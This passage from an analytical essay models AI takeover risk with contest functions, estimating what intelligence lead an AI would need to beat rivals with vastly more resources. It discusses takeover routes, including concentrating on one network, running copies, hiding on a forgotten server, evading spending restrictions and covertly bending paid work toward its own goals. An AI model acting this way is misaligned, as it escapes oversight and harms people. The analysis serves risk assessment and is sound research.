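Here R is the agent's resources and S is its rivals' resources. E is the agent's effectiveness, or how many dollars of rival spending each of its dollars can match. Intelligence enters the model only through E. The exponent *m* determines how reliably the stronger side wins. A side with twice the effective resources of the other wins 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67% if it is 1, and 80% if it is 2.

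Suppose an agent with $1 million faces rivals with $10 billion, which is 10,000 times as much. The contest is even when E × R equals S, so E has to be 10,000, whatever the exponent. If each unit of intelligence multiplies effectiveness by 1.15, the agent needs a lead of

log(10,000) / log(1.15) ≈ 66 units.

If each unit doubles effectiveness, a lead of about 13 units is enough. If the total multiplier can't exceed 1,000, no lead is large enough, and with an exponent of 1 the agent's chance never rises above 1,000 in 11,000, or about 9%.

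This table gives the lead in intelligence that the agent needs for an even chance:

| Effect of each unit on effectiveness | Rivals have 100 times the resources | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.05 | 94 | 189 | 283 |
| × 1.15 | 33 | 66 | 99 |
| × 1.5 | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| × 2 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| × 1.15, up to a total of 1,000 | 33 | Never | Never |

The return per unit affects the answer much more than the gap in resources does. If each unit multiplies effectiveness by 1.15, multiplying the rivals' money by another hundred adds 33 units. Lowering the multiplier from 1.15 to 1.05 adds 123. Among Swedish CEOs, one standard deviation of intelligence was associated with about 13% more pay, so 1.15 isn't an absurd guess. But 66 standard deviations would be an IQ of 1,090, far beyond the range where IQ scores mean anything.

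Small changes to the formula can matter as much as the inputs. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews a version for lawsuits and political campaigns that applies the exponent to resources before multiplying by effectiveness, making the agent's strength E × R^m. In this version, with a factor of 1.15 per unit, breaking even takes 33 units if *m* is 0.5 and 132 if it is 2. The idea that intelligence makes resources more effective is compatible with both versions.

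The model also treats the rivals as one side. In Hirshleifer's formula for several players, each player's chance is its own term divided by the sum of everyone's. If *m* is 1, splitting the $10 billion among 10,000 separate rivals with $1 million each makes no difference. If *m* is 2, the split means the agent needs an effectiveness of only 100 for an even chance of winning, or 33 units instead of 66. Cortés would have had a much harder time if the peoples of Mexico had all fought on the same side.

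Finally, the chance of winning might depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio suits a uniform battlefield where everyone has full information, while the difference suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired. A side that commits no resources, such as a genius in a locked room, always loses in the ratio version because its intelligence has nothing to multiply, but it has some chance in the difference version. The difference version may better describe an AI system hiding on a forgotten server.

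### Charlotte and David

Grace asks whether Charlotte, if she has more control than David now, will tend to have an even larger share later. She also asks whether Charlotte will gain on David if she is more intelligent but he has more control. Grace says she knows of no theoretical reason why greater intelligence should outweigh other advantages in the long run.

In the contest model, the answer to her first question depends on the exponent. de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, simulate players who stake resources against their neighbours, with the winner taking the loser's stake. Suppose Charlotte stakes 90 coins, David stakes 10, and they are equally intelligent:

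| Exponent | Charlotte's chance of winning | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | −15 coins |
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 98.8% | +8.8 coins |

Above 1, having more resources brings still more. Below 1, the poorer side tends to catch up.

Some people expect a lead in AI to reinforce itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, beyond a certain point, the leader could keep or even increase its advantage indefinitely. A report by the research organisation RAND introduces a "decisive economic advantage", in which AI capabilities, deployment and reinvestment form feedback loops that widen the gap until rivals can't catch up. In the contest model, both correspond to something like an exponent above 1, at least once the leader is far enough ahead.

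Grace's second question is about growth. If the more intelligent agent's resources grow 10% a year faster than its rivals', it closes a 10,000-fold gap in

log(10,000) / log(1.1) ≈ 97 years.

If they grow only 1% a year faster, it takes about 926 years. Growth also weakens the protection of a cap. An agent whose effectiveness is capped at 1,000 has an even chance once the gap shrinks from 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold, which takes about 24 years at 10% and 231 years at 1%.

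These calculations assume the faster growth, but the contest model can also show when intelligence would produce it. Suppose everyone's combined resources grow by 3% a year, and Charlotte and David divide the new resources according to the formula. Charlotte starts with a ten-thousandth of David's resources.

With an exponent of 1, any lead in effectiveness eventually lets her overtake David. If she is twice as effective, she overtakes him in about 340 years. To outgrow him by 10% a year while she is still small, she must be about 4.4 times as effective, which takes only 11 units of intelligence if each unit multiplies effectiveness by 1.15. A patient agent therefore needs much less intelligence than one that has to win immediately.

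Charlotte now has a 10,000th of David's resources. With an exponent of 2, she gains ground only if she is more than 100 times as effective as he is. If she is 50 times as effective, her effective resources are a 200th of his, and squaring that gives her a 40,000th of what he gets. This is less than her present ratio, so she falls further behind every year. If she is 200 times as effective, she gets a 2,500th of what he gets, so she catches up.

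With an exponent of 0.5, Charlotte catches up even if she is no more intelligent than David, but she never takes everything. If she is twice as effective, she ends up with two-thirds of the total.

Grace is therefore right that the side with a lead in intelligence needn't win in the end. But whether it does depends on quantities that someone could try to measure, such as how the market shares of large and small firms change when one of them improves.

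### A single scale with equal units

The model assumes that one number can represent intelligence and that each unit multiplies effectiveness by the same amount at every level. Games come closest to meeting these conditions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength).

A player's expected score is then their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. This is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, so a 10,000-fold disadvantage in resources corresponds to 1,600 Elo points. A unit that multiplies effectiveness by 1.15 adds about 24 points. The queen that Leela gave up in blitz was equivalent to about a 1,300-fold difference in resources.

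Research on board games also provides a measured exponent. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Over most of the range, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, but the gains levelled off as the programs approached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games, the share Tullock's formula gives with an exponent of 1.

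*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the method to tasks an agent performs alone. It treats two agents' scores on the same task as a game that the higher score wins, and fits a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute. This is evidence that a scale can have regular units. But both studies relate performance to compute, so they don't show what a unit of intelligence adds.

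Outside games, neither intelligence nor control has an accepted scale. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Researchers could test a proposed scale by rating AI systems on one set of contests and using the ratings to predict their results in others. They could also check whether a ten-point lead gives the same odds of winning between two weak systems as between two strong ones.

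### The shape of the curve

Ord's point that a ceiling can depend on the scale also applies to comparisons of AI systems. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers who keep spending more on compute will stay ahead of developers on a fixed budget. In its example, two software engineers use AI. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model eventually does nearly as well as an expensive one. The other engineer wants the AI to complete the longest tasks it can, and keeps benefiting from the more expensive model.

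Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming that growth is reasonably regular. This double logarithm rises only from 1 to 2 when compute increases from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ operations.

A win rate has an upper limit too. With an exponent of 1, an agent has to become 11 times as effective to raise its win rate from 90% to 99%, so a plot of win rates would flatten even if effectiveness kept growing.

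A better way to find the shape is to increase the stronger side's handicap until the contest is even again, as in chess at piece odds. If each improvement lets the stronger side give up the same proportion of its remaining resources, its effectiveness is growing exponentially. If the handicap stops increasing as the stronger side improves, effectiveness has a cap. Luuk's limit on how much intelligence can speed up research can't be used as that cap, because it comes from treating intelligence as a probability.

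### From one field to another

A multiplier estimated from hacking may be wrong for persuasion or manufacturing. Suppose an agent has to win in both hacking and persuasion against rivals with 10,000 times its resources, and its multiplier is 10,000 in hacking and 100 in persuasion. With an exponent of 1, its chances are 50% in hacking and 1% in persuasion, so it wins both about 0.5% of the time. Using the hacking multiplier for both would give 25%, which is 50 times too high.

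Tullock's function may also fit some fields better than others. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as particularly suitable for market competition and investment in cybersecurity, where a side can partly succeed. The paper contrasts the function with the classic Colonel Blotto game, in which rivals divide their forces among several battlefields and whoever sends more forces to a battlefield wins it outright.

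That game points to another problem with using total resources. Humanity may have $10 billion for every $1 million the agent has, but spend only a thousandth of it defending one computer network. If the agent puts everything into attacking that network, it faces a tenfold disadvantage instead of a 10,000-fold one. At 1.15 per unit, it needs a lead of about 16 units instead of 66.

Researchers could test how far a multiplier transfers by entering the same AI systems in several kinds of contest, with the same budgets, and comparing the results.

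### Access and ownership

The formula assumes that the agent can spend its resources wherever they would help. An AI that can't use the $1 million in its account has no effective resources, so an estimate would need data on how often more capable systems get past such restrictions.

Access also determines how fast an agent's resources grow, since Grace expects the earnings to go to the AI systems' owners. If an AI's work would let its resources grow 10% a year faster than everyone else's, but its owners keep nine-tenths of that gain, the gap takes 926 years to close instead of 97. If the owners keep all of it, the gap never closes. But Grace mentions that an AI that writes advertisements without pay might be able to word them so that they also slightly further its own goals.

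The evidence for this assumption would be economic and legal as well as technical. It would cover whether AI systems can hold money, who receives what they earn, and how often people notice when a system uses its work for another purpose.

### Tools and copies

Only the difference in effectiveness between the two sides matters, so an estimate has to include the AI tools that people would have. If these tools make people 100 times as effective, the agent's 10,000-fold disadvantage becomes a million-fold one. If each unit of lead multiplies the agent's effectiveness by 1.15, it then needs a lead of 99 units. A good test would give people the best tools they could safely use and time to practise with them.

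An estimate could count copies of the agent twice, once as resources and once as intelligence. Suppose the agent can run 1,000 copies of itself, each as effective as the original. Counting them as resources reduces its disadvantage from 10,000-fold to tenfold. Counting them as intelligence too would multiply by 1,000 again, making the agent look like a 100-to-1 favourite when the odds are 10 to 1 against it. The simplest rule is to count hardware and copies as resources, and to measure intelligence by what one copy achieves on fixed hardware.

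Researchers would still need to find out whether 1,000 copies achieve 1,000 times as much as one. Human groups may be a poor guide. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment in which people put less effort into a contest in a group than alone, because everyone in the group shared the benefit. Copies with a common goal might not have this problem, although they might all make the same mistakes. Testing two models, each with several different numbers of copies, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the number of copies.

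### Whether the agent competes at all

The formula gives the chance that an agent wins if it tries to. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. In games without a fixed end, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear position (57% to 43%) but won none of its contests, because its opponents expected it not to use the weapons. When it showed it was willing to use them, its win rate rose to 75%. A model with the same resources can therefore get very different results depending on what it is willing to do and what its opponents expect.

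Grace also doubts that taking over the world would be worthwhile for most goals. She would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe might help, but gaining that control would take an enormous amount of effort. An AI might find it much easier than she would, but a takeover would be its best plan only if it were easier than every other way of achieving its goal.

Trade is one of those alternatives. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and an AI bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in exchange for what they provide, and either side may lose output if the bargaining fails. Researchers can't predict which course an agent would take from the return to intelligence alone. They would also need evidence about its goals, such as whether it uses opportunities to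 gain control when nobody has asked it to.

### Fitting the model to data

Even if every term were clearly defined, the exponent and the multiplier would be hard to estimate from real conflicts. Jia and colleagues note that nobody can observe effort directly, so researchers use substitutes such as troop numbers, casualties or money. These leave out factors such as morale and logistics, so an estimate that attributed every unexplained victory to intelligence would mistake the effects of those factors for the effects of intelligence.

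The course of a contest also changes how hard people try. A basketball coach whose team is far ahead may rest the best players, which makes the stronger team look weaker than it is. When analysing American professional basketball, Jia therefore excluded games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters. In a conflict with an AI, people might instead try much harder once they realised they were losing.

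A numerical estimate also requires each side to win sometimes. If a program beats people in every game, the results fit an effectiveness of a million as well as they fit a thousand. If an AI has never defeated a government, any sufficiently small number fits. Handicaps can solve this problem in chess and in simulated networks, but nobody can repeat a real political crisis with one side's resources cut in half.

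Jia and colleagues add that the best data come from contests between two individuals. A struggle for control of the world would involve teams, which have to coordinate their members, and three or more sides, which can form coalitions.

### Models that answer neighbouring questions

The published models closest to the estimate TruePath wanted address different questions. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) uses a contest function to model competition between teams of AI developers. In its winner-takes-all race, only the most competitive teams take part. RAND's model compares competing blocs.

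*AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how investment, resources and competition between countries might interact as AI becomes a source of national power. It identifies the feedback loops but leaves the equations and data to future work. The mutualism model includes a number for the AI's capability, defined as how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. This number is close to E, but someone would still have to find out how it rises with intelligence.

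### A curve or a threshold

Many decisions require only part of the curve. A government might only need to know whether a particular AI system has passed a named threshold, such as a decisive strategic advantage. In the contest model, it could define that threshold as a 90% chance of defeating all rivals. With an exponent of 1 and a 10,000-fold disadvantage, the system passes if its effectiveness is at least 90,000.

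This is a much easier question because it doesn't need a scale of intelligence. A rough upper limit may be enough. If tests showed that the system's effectiveness was below 1,000, it wouldn't matter whether the true figure was 3 or 300. But the answer applies only to that system with those resources. It is little help in predicting how effective a successor would be, because that depends on the curve. If a system has an effectiveness of 100 now, ten more units of intelligence would raise it to about 400 if each unit multiplies effectiveness by 1.15, but to over 100,000 if each unit doubles it.

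Luuk's account of a fast takeover has five steps: a superintelligent agent exists, it has or quickly acquires the critical knowledge, it quickly turns that knowledge into a dangerous degree of access, the combination makes it capable of catastrophe, and misuse follows quickly. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 50% each, it has a 3% chance.

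Luuk presents these conditions as sufficient but not necessary for a catastrophe, so the result is a lower bound on the overall risk. A slow accumulation of resources could also lead to a catastrophe without meeting them. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that blocking one pathway leaves others open, and decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

The thresholds also differ in how much intelligence they involve. In the route that Luuk calls a disaster waiting to happen, dangerous equipment already exists and only a narrow authorisation barrier keeps an AI from using it. The people responsible for the equipment could assess that risk by testing the barrier against current AI systems, without first working out what a far more intelligent system could do.
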